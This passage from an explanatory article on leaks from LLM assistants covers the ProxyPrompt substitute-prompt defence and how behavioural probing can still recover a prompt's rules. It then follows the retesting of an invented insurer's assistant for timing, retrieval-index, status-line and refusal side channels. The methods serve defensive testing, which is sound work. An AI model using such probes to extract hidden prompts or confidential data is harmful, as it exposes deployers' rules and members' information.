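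A real attacker couldn't compare attempts with the actual prompt, so this is a worst case. But even a paraphrase would reveal the insurer's $2,000 rule. The fixed refusal also helps an attacker a little, because it confirms that the request triggered a defence.

### ProxyPrompt

ProxyPrompt, which LeakBench doesn't include, replaces the system prompt with a substitute that gets the model to do the same job. The substitute doesn't make sense as a copy of the original, so an attacker who extracts it should learn little. In its designers' tests of 264 combinations of a model and a prompt, ProxyPrompt protected 250 (94.70%) and the next-best defence protected 113 (42.80%).

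A prompt counted as protected if the extraction attacks failed to recover it. LeakBench uses a different measure, so these results don't show whether ProxyPrompt is better than AREA.

It also doesn't measure whether an attacker can work out the prompt's rules. An attacker who knows about the substitute can ignore its text and ask how the assistant would treat several amounts. If the original prompt made the assistant treat $1,900 and $2,100 differently, a good substitute has to do the same. The better the substitute preserves the prompt's behaviour, the more of the rule an attacker can learn from these questions.

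### Fixing and retesting the insurer's assistant

The insurer's developers start with three rows of the channel table: the error message, the file names and the status line. (The results below are invented, like the insurer.)

The team changes the error message to "We can't show that claim" and returns it with the same status code for both unused claim numbers and other members' claims. When the tester repeats the paired test, the message and code match, but the reply takes 40 milliseconds for an unused number and 180 for another member's claim, because the software fetches the record before checking whose it is.

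The developers therefore change the database query to return a claim only if it has the requested number and belongs to the member making the request. The query now returns nothing whether the claim doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, and in 200 more trials the tester can't tell the response times for the two cases apart. The drawback is that a member who mistypes a claim number gets a less helpful message.

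To stop the file names from leaking, the developers move the investigation files to a separate index that the assistant can't search. The tester then asks 20 questions about Northgate Clinic, deletes the clinic's file and asks them again. The file names, relevance scores and number of results are the same both times. Members can still see which page of the handbook an answer came from, but the insurer now has to maintain two indexes.

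The status line used to show "Checking with investigations..." for some claims. It now shows "Checking your claim..." for all of them, and the server no longer sends tool names to the browser. The tester compares two fictitious claims, only one of which is under investigation, and finds no difference in the status line or the streamed events.

But the assistant can still see which claims are under investigation and might mention it in an answer. The developers add a filter that replaces any such answer with "I can't help with that request." The tester then asks about each claim 50 times and gets the refusal nine times for the claim under investigation and never for the other. If refusals were unrelated to investigations, the chance of all nine falling on that claim would be about 1 in 760.

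The filter has removed the word "investigation", but its refusal reveals the same information because it appears only for investigated claims. A politer refusal would have the same problem.

The developers remove the filter and the tool that contacted the investigators, and they change the claim lookup so that it no longer returns information about investigations. The model now receives the same information about both claims, apart from the claim numbers. The assistant refuses none of another 50 questions about each claim, and a classifier trained on some of the replies does no better than chance on the rest.

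The assistant can no longer tell which slow claims need special handling, so the insurer has to refer every member with a slow claim to the same phone line. Giving members with investigated claims a different number would recreate the leak.
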